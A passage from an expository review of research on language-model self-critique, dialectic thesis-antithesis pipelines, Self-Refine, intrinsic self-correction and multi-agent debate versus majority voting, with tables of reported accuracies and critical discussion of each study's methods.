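Abdali and colleagues set three conditions for a synthesis. Consistency means that it doesn't contradict itself. Preservation means that it keeps whatever the thesis and antithesis have in common. They treat each text as a set of claims and write this condition as *S*ᵢ ⊇ *T*ᵢ ∩ *A*ᵢ. Progress means that the synthesis goes beyond the thesis.

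Nothing guarantees that the model's text meets these conditions. The paper also gives the probability of a whole round as the probability of the thesis, times that of the antithesis given the thesis, times that of the synthesis given both. But this formula only describes the order in which the model writes the texts, and it would also hold for a synthesis full of contradictions. The prompts request a consistent synthesis, and the panel gives an opinion on some of the syntheses, but no program checks the claims.

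A synthesis can also meet the conditions and be wrong. Copying either the thesis or the antithesis always satisfies preservation. If the thesis and antithesis share a false assumption, preservation requires the synthesis to keep it. Progress is a poor requirement for a problem with one right answer, because a model that has already found the answer should repeat it.

The paper nevertheless says that preservation narrows the range of solutions and consistently reduces the variation between runs. Its table doesn't show this. In the three maths tests with the two GPT models, the spread was smaller than Self-Refine's in one case, equal in another and larger in four.

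### Accuracy on maths and general knowledge

Abdali and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. GSM-8k consists of school maths word problems. GSM-Symbolic varies the names and numbers in such problems, and GSM-hard uses larger numbers. MMLU Pro is a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, with more answer options. The competing methods were Self-Refine and single-pass prompts with and without worked examples and chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best competing method, then for the dialectic procedure.

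| Model | GSM-8k | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-hard | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4 → 95.5 | 85.2 → 88.4 | 65.5 → 64.6 | 74.9 → 74.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.3 → 94.0 | 70.9 → 77.0 | 57.4 → 57.4 | 63.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.8 → 90.7 | 58.7 → 62.3 | 51.7 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 49.9 |
| Phi-4 | 95.0 → 95.4 | 83.9 → 84.9 | 62.9 → 63.5 | 71.1 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.3 → 93.3 | 77.4 → 78.4 | 58.5 → 65.8 | 60.1 → 61.3 |

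The procedure never gained more than a point on GSM-8k. Its clearest gains were 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.1 for GPT-4o-mini on GSM-Symbolic, and 7.3 for Qwen3 8B on GSM-hard. It lost 0.9 points with GPT-4o on GSM-hard and 0.2 with Phi-4 on MMLU Pro.

Each dialectic figure is the better result from two temperature schedules for that model and test. The competing methods' figures were not chosen this way, but the advantage is small. With the worse schedule, the procedure still beats the best competitor in 13 of the 20 cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still gain 2.7 and 6.0 points on GSM-Symbolic, though most of the narrow leads on GSM-8k shrink or disappear.

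The smaller differences are also hard to interpret because the figures for the three open-weight models, Phi-4 and the two Qwen models, may each come from a single run. The paper reports a spread of 0.000 for these models on every method and test, but repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0 would hardly ever agree to a tenth of a point. If each figure does come from a single run, a one-point gain could easily be chance.

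A more serious omission is self-consistency, since the table includes no vote of any size. The procedure can take seven model calls, one for the first answer and two in each of three rounds, so a vote among seven independent answers would be a natural baseline. Mirzaei's smallest model gained more than ten points from voting alone, although with sixteen answers, so a vote might match or exceed the procedure's gains on GSM-Symbolic. The comparison with Self-Refine is still useful because that method also uses extra calls for revision, and the results suggest that the Hegelian way of revising works better on some tests.

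The reason for the improvement is less clear. Abdali and colleagues attribute the gains on GSM-Symbolic to the repair of structural errors, but they report only total scores, not hold and repair rates. The checklist of mistakes may also have contributed, as may formatting. The checklist covers inconsistent answer formats, and the later prompts require a fixed closing phrase, so a second pass could earn credit for a right answer that the scoring script had failed to read. On MMLU Pro, adding worked examples to a single-pass prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 59.3% to 50.5%, so the way a prompt presents the task made a large difference.

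The paper also proposes that models with longer context windows gain more because the whole exchange fits, but this is inconsistent with its own results. Three rounds need only a few thousand tokens, and even Phi-4, which had the shortest window, could read 16,000. Qwen3 8B gained the most on GSM-hard, though its window was far shorter than GPT-4o's.

### New ideas, judged by other models

New ideas have no reference answers to be scored against, so Abdali and colleagues relied on the panel's votes to judge them. They ran GPT-4o hundreds of times on propositions about maths, physics, economics and philosophy.

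One run began with the statement that energy is continuous. The antithesis objected that atoms have discrete energy levels, and the synthesis concluded that energy is continuous in classical physics and quantised in quantum physics. After five rounds, the final idea added that quantum field theory can connect the two descriptions, but that physicists should examine its limits at intermediate scales. The panel voted this idea valid and novel. It reasonably summarises familiar physics and recommends further study, but it contains no new physical claim.

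Under the panel's instructions, the models compare each synthesis only with the thesis of the same round, not with earlier rounds or the scientific literature, and count any new information as novelty. A synthesis can therefore bring back an idea that an earlier round dropped and still pass as novel. In a run about the mathematics of infinity, the fourth synthesis ruled out physical measures such as time, which had been in the original proposition. The fifth brought back insights from physical measures, and the panel accepted it as novel.

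The novelty score is the fraction of rounds in a run that the panel voted novel. Because a run stops at its first failure, the score largely measures how long the run lasted. If the panel first rejects an idea's novelty in round four, the score is 3/4; if in round two, it is 1/2. A decay constant of θ = 0.3 scored highest. A high constant temperature also produced more novelty, but the model was more likely to drift off topic.

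Forced opposition didn't fully prevent repetition either. In the energy run, the model's responses in rounds three, four and five included the objection that "intermediate scales" had no clear definition, and none of the syntheses defined the term. Abdali and colleagues interpret repeated objections as a sign that an idea has become comprehensive and stable, but here the repetition looks more like a sign that the objection went unanswered. Elsewhere the model produced identical paragraphs, which made the researchers suspect that the service was returning stored replies. They also concede that they can't tell a creative idea from one memorized in training. The votes show that GPT-4o can keep elaborating a statement in ways that related models accept, but they don't show that it produces new scientific ideas.

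### Criticism with results to look at

A related Microsoft study gave the critic something to check the thesis against. In *Are Language Models Up to Sequential Optimization Problems?*, Abbasloo (2025) had models search for the highest point of a hidden landscape. The model chooses map coordinates, often by writing a short program, and a script returns the height at each. This repeats until the model reaches a fixed limit on queries. It succeeds if it finds a point within 5% of the maximum. Abbasloo generated the landscapes by program, so the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training, and set the limit at the number of queries a hand-built search method needed to succeed reliably.

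With a detailed prompt but no critic, GPT-4-32K, an older OpenAI model, always succeeded on landscapes with a single peak. It succeeded in 36% of runs on landscapes with a few lower peaks and in 4% on harder ones. In one run it got stuck on a coarse grid search for all 16 rounds, and in another it spent much of its budget around a lower peak.

Abbasloo's method, called ACE, adds a critic. An actor proposes a strategy, the thesis, and the script carries it out. The critic reads the strategy and the measured heights and writes an antithesis. The actor then uses the criticism and the results to produce an improved strategy, the synthesis. The critic only has to list potential problems and make constructive suggestions, and need not contradict the actor.

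The table shows how often each method succeeded in 100 runs on the landscapes with a few lower peaks. The last column gives the tokens used by GPT-3.5 Turbo, relative to the detailed prompt alone.

| Method | GPT-4-32K | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt alone | 36% | 16% | 7% | 1 |
| Self-reflection | 30% | 16% | 8% | 1.24 |
| Debate, two agents | 39% | 16% | 7% | 2.66 |
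| Vote, three agents | 38% | 27% | 10% | 3.29 |
| ACE | 88% | 29% | 22% | 2.27 |

The result for GPT-4-32K is far too large to be due to chance, and extra computation doesn't explain it. With seven agents, voting used 6.34 times as many tokens as the detailed prompt and succeeded in 27% of runs, while debate used 32 times as many and succeeded in 32%. ACE used 3.64 times as many with this model. On the harder landscapes, though, ACE succeeded in only 9% of runs, compared with 7% for each of the other multi-pass methods. With Llama, it did slightly worse than the detailed prompt.

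The vote is a weaker baseline here than on a maths problem. In every round, another model picked the agents' most common strategy, but a strategy's popularity doesn't make it more likely to find the highest peak. Abbasloo also told the critic to discourage the actor from chasing small improvements, the mistake that wasted the budget in the run above. The actor's prompt includes the 5% rule and a warning about lower peaks, but the printed part doesn't directly tell it to avoid chasing small improvements. Some of the gain may therefore come from better guidance.

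Abbasloo credits much of ACE's success to the measured heights. Every method received them, so they can't alone explain why ACE beat the others, but they gave its critic evidence that a critic of a maths answer lacks. To test ACE without such feedback, Abbasloo ran a modified version on MMLU questions with GPT-4-32K, and the large advantage disappeared. On 100 random questions it averaged 88.4, against 87.3 for a vote. It did better than the vote on college physics, with 85.0 against 81.1, but worse on high-school statistics, where it averaged 178.1, against 180.7 for the vote and 179.6 when the model answered once.

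## Self-critique without a duty to disagree

In most research on self-critique, the model gets no outside evidence, as in Abbasloo's MMLU test, and is allowed to approve its own output. This kind of self-critique has improved models' writing and how well they follow explicit rules. In tests from 2023, it either had no effect on reasoning or made it worse. Newer models benefit mainly on problems whose answers are easy to check.

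### Answer, feedback, revision

The best-known version is the loop that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from three prompts to one model. The first prompt asks for an answer. The second contains the question and the answer and asks for feedback. The third asks for an improved answer and contains the whole history, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*p*, *x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

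Here M is the model, *p* the revision prompt, *x* the question, and *y* and *f* the successive answers and pieces of feedback. The prompts include worked examples of feedback that identifies a specific fault and a way to fix it. For instance, a program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the revised program uses.

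Feedback and revision alternate up to four times, or until the feedback contains a stopping signal, whose form depends on the task. For acronyms, the feedback also includes ratings for qualities such as pronunciation and spelling, and the script keeps the highest-rated version instead of the last. In one run, the total rating went from 11 out of 25 to 17, then 12, then 17 again.

The table gives GPT-4's scores on the seven tasks.

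| Task | Score | One pass | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Using 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
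| School maths (GSM8K) | Correct answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference scores make the improvement look larger than it is. The two figures for conversation are shares of the same set of comparisons and add up to 100, so a "gain" of 49.2 points means the judge chose the revised reply about three times in four. The judge was GPT-4, which had also written both replies. When the researchers judged conversation replies themselves, without knowing which was which, they preferred the revised reply in 48% of cases and the first in 20%, and had no preference in the rest.

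Still, feedback improved the results. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Human judges also preferred the refined output to all four separately sampled first drafts, so having more drafts to choose from doesn't explain the improvement.

Maths was the exception. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues also tried revising only the answers that an answer key marked as wrong. ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 4.8, which means they corrected about 6% and 13% of their wrong answers. The models therefore had trouble fixing wrong answers as well as identifying them.

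In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already used critique and revision to change a model's conduct rather than to improve its accuracy. They gave a model requests meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, then asked it to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply without it. Each of four rounds used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and the researchers trained a new model on the revisions so that it would reply that way from the start. The wording of the critique prompt presupposes a fault, but that does little damage when most first replies are harmful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. With large models, asking for a revision directly worked about as well as asking for a critique first. Helpfulness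 scores fell as the rounds went on.

### Reviewing an answer without an answer key

Other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning, about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to the use of the answer key. In those experiments, a script checked each answer against the key and ended the loop once the answer was right. A correct answer could therefore never be changed, so the hold rate was fixed at 100% and accuracy could not fall.

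Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key. After the model's first answer, they told it, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". In a third prompt, they asked it to improve the answer based on those problems. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 answered 200 from each. Both models answered 100 HotpotQA questions without the passages. The table shows the percentage correct.

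| Model and test | One pass | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

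Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence of skill on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options. Someone who knows the first choice was wrong and guesses among the other four is right a quarter of the time, and a second guess among the remaining three raises the chance of finding the answer to half. Random guessing would therefore have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

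Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA in one round, so its hold rate, the share of right answers it kept, was at most 50%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test often look somewhat relevant, so a model that has to find a problem with its choice can easily argue for another. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 left its answer unchanged about 75% of the time after two rounds. When it changed an answer, it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

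Asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. None of the wordings raised either model's accuracy, but the choice of wording made a large difference to Llama 2. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt said the answer could be right or wrong and asked for serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the verifying prompt did worst, lowering Llama 2's accuracy from 64.0% to 24.0%. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy changed less. On GSM8K, the verifying prompt lowered it from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200.

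### Moving the feedback into the first prompt

Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's successes, writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt didn't clearly require the model to use every concept. The feedback step then asked which concepts were missing, so the model was clearly told to include them all only after its first attempt.

They added one sentence to the first prompt, asking for a paragraph that includes all of the concepts. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8% of them in a single call. With the original prompts, it had covered 53.0% at first and 61.1% after self-correction, which took seven calls. Madaan and colleagues had published a result of 67.0% for ChatGPT. Running the same self-correction on the output of the better prompt lowered coverage from 81.8% to 75.1%.

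This result doesn't explain away all of Self-Refine's gains, because Huang and colleagues reran only this task. But several of the other tasks also have requirements that could go into the first prompt, such as that the code should be fast or the review strongly negative. The number of calls matters too. Huang and colleagues found that debate did worse than a vote among the same number of answers.

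### The case for an intrinsic ability

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that biased prompts and too much randomness had hidden models' real ability to correct themselves. They illustrated the effect of biased prompts with a CommonSenseQA question about where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it objected that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When a neutral prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

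Their second point concerns the temperature setting. Suppose that a model reviewing its answer would approve it with probability α at a temperature of 1. At temperature *T*, the probability becomes

α^(1/*T*) / (α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*))

With α = 0.7, the model approves 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 84% at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches 0. At a high temperature, a model that is more likely than not to keep a right answer will therefore still sometimes drop it by chance. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

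With neutral prompts and a temperature of 0, accuracy on CommonSenseQA no longer collapsed after review, but it changed only slightly. When GPT-3.5 reasoned in writing before its first answer, review raised accuracy from 75.92% to 76.49% if the model gave its reasons before its verdict, and to 76.00% if it gave the verdict first. Out of 1,221 questions, that is seven more correct answers in the first case and one more in the second. When the first answer had no written reasoning, a review that began with reasons raised accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score as a single pass with chain of thought. A review that began with the verdict lowered it to 74.77%.

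The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues showed that a prompt that presumes a fault can greatly lower a model's score. A neutral prompt mostly prevents the drop. Temperature explains less of it, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 still lost accuracy at temperature 0 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. On CommonSenseQA, the remaining gain from intrinsic self-correction is half a point, and the model has to write two more responses to achieve it.

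### Newer models gain where checking is easy

Models have improved a lot since then, and some now gain from review. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models, ranging from Mistral Large to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with neutral prompts at a temperature of 0. The clearest gains came on SAT puzzles. Each puzzle consists of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the solver has to give every variable a value so that all the clauses are true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires looking at each clause. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

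The table shows hold and repair rates, in that order, as percentages calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers. It covers the SAT puzzles, the open-answer questions in BBEH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks), and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 94 / 50 | 76 / 15 | 37 / 10 |
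| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 74 | 76 / 14 | 23 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | over 99 / 68 | 93 / 22 | 37 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | over 99 / 58 | 75 / 24 | 48 / 19 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 100 | over 99 / 9 | 73 / 16 |

Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five, also kept the largest share of its right answers on all three tests. (The Humanity's Last Exam figures are for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google withdrew the Gemini 3 preview during the experiments.) It repaired all seven of its wrong SAT answers but only 9% of its wrong BBEH answers, a smaller share than any other model. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the most accurate model, a DeepSeek model with 94% of its first answers right, also repaired a smaller share of its errors (16.7%) than GPT-3.5 (26.8%) or a Claude model (29.1%). Asking a stronger model to review its own answers therefore seems safer, though it won't necessarily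 repair a larger share of its mistakes.

On Humanity's Last Exam, every model except Gemini Pro changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained slightly overall, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Claude Haiku started at 11.0%, kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers and finished at 13.5%. Much of this looks like one guess replacing another.

Gains from review also varied across tasks within BBEH. Two other models rated 23 of the tasks for how much reasoning they need and how easily someone could check an answer. Tasks rated higher on either scale tended to gain more. Logic puzzles about who owns or does what gained 16.2 points on average, whereas film recommendation lost 4.3. In the word game Codenames, which has no right answer to check against, Claude Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues on review and its score fell. But frequent revision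 isn't harmful in itself, since another model replaced 85% of its clues and did better.

The first pass in this experiment may also be weak. The SAT review prompt tells the model to check each clause in turn, while the first prompt only asks for values that satisfy them all. The first prompt could have asked for the same check. On BBEH's open questions, the first prompt calls the model a "precise short-answer engine" and doesn't ask for reasoning, but the revision prompt does. The researchers took care not to add information about the task at the review stage, but advice on how to work can raise a score too. They didn't compare the method with a vote among independent answers.

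The effect of self-critique can depend on how good the first answer is. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangu-7B, a small open-weight model, with its thinking mode off and on. On a coding test of 164 problems, critique and revision raised the score from 84.2% to 89.0% with thinking off. With thinking on, they lowered it from 95.7% to 91.5%, a loss of seven problems. But on harder school maths and on science questions, critique and revision with thinking off scored about two points higher than a single pass with thinking on, so a better first answer doesn't always make critique and revision redundant.

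### Finding the error is the hard part

For open-ended work, the evidence on fairly recent models is less encouraging. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays and mathematics. A response passed only if it met every item on a checklist, about ten on average. The models could revise over five turns or stop early.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%, although developers had trained it to reason at length. No model gained more than 2.6 points overall. Gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points. When the researchers instead told the models after each turn which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%.

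In another version of the test, the models were given the complete checklist after the first turn but were not told which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one revision. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often correct an answer but fail to identify what needs correcting. That is plausible, but the test exaggerates the gap. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so an item can give away part of the solution. Nobody tried putting the checklist in the first prompt either, as Huang and colleagues had done with the missing instruction.

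Repeating the review didn't help DeepSeek-R1 find its errors. From the first turn to the second, it kept 94% of what was right and repaired under 3% of what was wrong. From the second to the third, it kept only 57% and repaired 14%. These percentages appear to count checklist items. Yang and colleagues assumed constant rates in their account of repeated rounds, but here the rates changed greatly between turns. The model also wrote much less reasoning after the first turn and mostly confirmed that its existing solution was consistent.

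A model can also correct an error it never identified. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, so it must have made many of the corrections by solving the problem again. Adding the model's own guess about where the error was lowered Claude's correction rate to 12.8% and GPT-3.5's to 15.5%, perhaps because a wrong guess directed the second attempt to the wrong step. If most corrections come from fresh attempts, sampling independent answers and taking a vote might have the same effect without exposing the model to its earlier mistake.

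Whose error it appears to be also matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places. In one condition the user's message contained the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

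A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

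A dialectic pipeline partly avoids this problem because the script puts the thesis into a new prompt, much as Tsui put the error into the user's message. But the benefit may be small for real mistakes. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### What compulsory disagreement changes

In the Self-Refine maths test, ChatGPT approved at least three-quarters of its own wrong answers. If it had been required to disagree, it would have objected to all of them, but also to all its right answers, which outnumbered the wrong ones by about three to one.

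Suppose the synthesis corrects 30% of the wrong first answers. ChatGPT's first answers are 74.8% accurate, so the pipeline breaks even if the synthesis abandons 10% of the right ones. For GPT-4, whose first answers are 92.9% accurate, the break-even point is only 2.3%. GPT-3.5 abandoned at least half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA after a prompt that told it to find problems but didn't require a different answer.

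Compulsory objections are also less informative. When a model is free to approve an answer, its decision to object is some evidence of a mistake. If it objects every time, the fact that it objected is not evidence of a mistake, and the last pass has to judge whether the objection is true. This is easy on a SAT puzzle because the model can check the disputed clause, but the models did well on those puzzles without being required to object. On a question like the one about the snake, an objection can be true but irrelevant, because snakes do live in forests but the right answer is still the field.

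## Several copies debating, compared with a simple vote

When copies of a model reach different answers, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement in multi-agent debate is a sign of a mistake, unlike an objection the model was told to make. A script can also use that disagreement without any debate, by taking a vote. In most tests with ordinary prompts, voting does about as well as debate or better, with less computation. Research from 2026 describes conditions under which debate can do better, usually by a few percentage points.

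### How the copies debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) introduced the form of multi-agent debate that many later studies use. The copies answer separately, revise after reading one another's responses, and vote after a fixed number of rounds. No copy has to disagree with another. For their version in *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prompt each copy to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice".

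*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2024) assigns sides instead. One copy argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a third decides between them. This closely resembles a dialectic pipeline with forced opposition, except that a separate copy plays each role.

Huang and colleagues ran Du's debate protocol on GSM8K alongside their self-correction tests. Three copies each answered once and revised twice, producing nine responses per question. Debate scored 83.0%, and a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

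### Five copies on seven tests

Choi and colleagues measured how much of debate's benefit comes from the exchange and how much from having several answers. They ran five copies each of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for two, three or five rounds. In the full version, every copy saw all the responses. In a sparse version, each copy saw only some of them, and in a centralised version, one copy combined the others' responses.

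The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The debate columns show the version with the highest average for each model, which was two rounds of full debate for Qwen and two rounds of sparse debate for Llama.

| Test | Qwen, one answer | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one answer | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
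| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| Medicine (MMLU) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic (MMLU) | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Picking the reply people preferred | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
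| Average | 72.05 | 73.77 | 76.91 | 62.03 | 69.90 | 72.42 |

The vote had the higher average for both models, even though it needed five responses per question and two rounds of debate needed fifteen. Longer debates did worse. Qwen's average in the full version fell from 73.77% after two rounds to 70.50% after five.

Qwen's result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, though. Without it, Qwen averages 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with a vote, while Llama still scores 2.3 points higher with a vote than with debate.

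Voting works so well on arithmetic because wrong answers rarely match. If five copies are each right 81.4% of the time, independently of one another, at least three are right on about 95% of questions. But when the wrong answers all differ, two right answers are enough to win, and at least two copies are right on 99.5% of questions, close to the 99.0% Qwen scored. A multiple-choice test has only a few wrong options, so wrong answers match more often and voting helps less.

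Results were similar for a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The vote matched or slightly beat the best debate on the two tests Choi and colleagues tried. With three copies of GPT-4, the vote and the best debate were within a point of each other on all four tests. Debate beat the vote on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

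The way a script extracts final answers can change whether debate or a vote scores higher. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method on Qwen's GSM8K responses, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told each copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the gains in earlier studies may therefore have come from debate producing answers that were easier for the script to extract.

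### Why the exchange is neutral on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of debate. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. They call this probability the copy's belief. When a copy reads a response, it adds 1 to the weight of that response's answer.

In an example with two options, each copy starts with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It then reads three answers, each with a 2/3 chance of being right. The table shows the possible outcomes.

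| Right answers among the three | Probability | New weights | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 2 and 4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4 and 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5 and 1 | 5/6 |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding the results gives 18/27, or 2/3, the same as the copy's initial belief. Debate made this copy more likely to be right in some cases and less likely in others, and the two effects cancelled.

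The same holds for any weights. Let *a* be the weight on the right answer, *s* the total weight and *p* = *a*/*s* the belief. A copy that reads *n* answers, each right with probability *p*, expects to see *np* right ones. Its expected new belief is

(*a* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = (*ps* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. The result holds from round to round, so more rounds of debate don't help either.

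In this example, three independent answers are each right with probability 2/3, and a majority vote raises the probability to 20/27, or 74.1%. If the copies debate for one round before voting, the vote is right with probability only 72.4%. Each copy is as accurate after the debate as before, but the copies have all read the same three answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, which is true if all copies start with the same weights and read all the answers. The proof also assumes that a copy counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so an argument that exposes a calculation error has no more influence than a bare wrong answer. A defender of debate would reject this second assumption, since the purpose of debate is to let good arguments win.

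Debate left average accuracy roughly unchanged in only some of the tests. Qwen's average accuracy per copy on CommonSenseQA went from 82.3% after the first round of debate to 83.4% after the fifth, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The published series also misses any change during the first round, because it starts after that round. On arithmetic, single answers were right 81.4% of the time, but the copies averaged 54.0% after one round. On GSM8K the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. The first round seems to have lowered accuracy substantially on these two tests, which the counting model doesn't predict.

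### What the result means for one model

Choi and colleagues show that when a copy rereads only its own previous answer, its average belief in the right answer also stays the same. With starting weights of 2 and 1, the thesis is right with probability 2/3. Rereading a right thesis raises the belief to 3/4, and rereading a wrong one lowers it to 1/2, so the average is still 2/3. An antithesis that is just another free attempt by the same model would leave the average unchanged for the same reason.

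Forced opposition does harm if the model only counts answers. With two options, the thesis names one and the antithesis has to name the other, so each gains a weight of 1. Whichever answer comes first, the weights go from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, and belief in the favoured answer falls from 2/3 to 3/5. The opposition always pulls the model towards an even split, so a dialectic pipeline can gain from a forced antithesis only if the synthesis step evaluates the reasons well enough to offset this pull.

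Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which a script with the answer key stopped a copy from changing its answer once it was right. This prevented right answers from being lost, as in the self-correction studies that used an answer key, and raised Qwen's average after five rounds of full debate to 82.9%, well above the vote. In a version without the key, they let a copy keep its answer if it matched the majority. Two rounds of debate then averaged 76.25%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote's 76.91%.

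### Weighting answers by confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each copy state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. In their model of debate, a confident answer carries more weight than a hesitant one. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises instead of staying the same.

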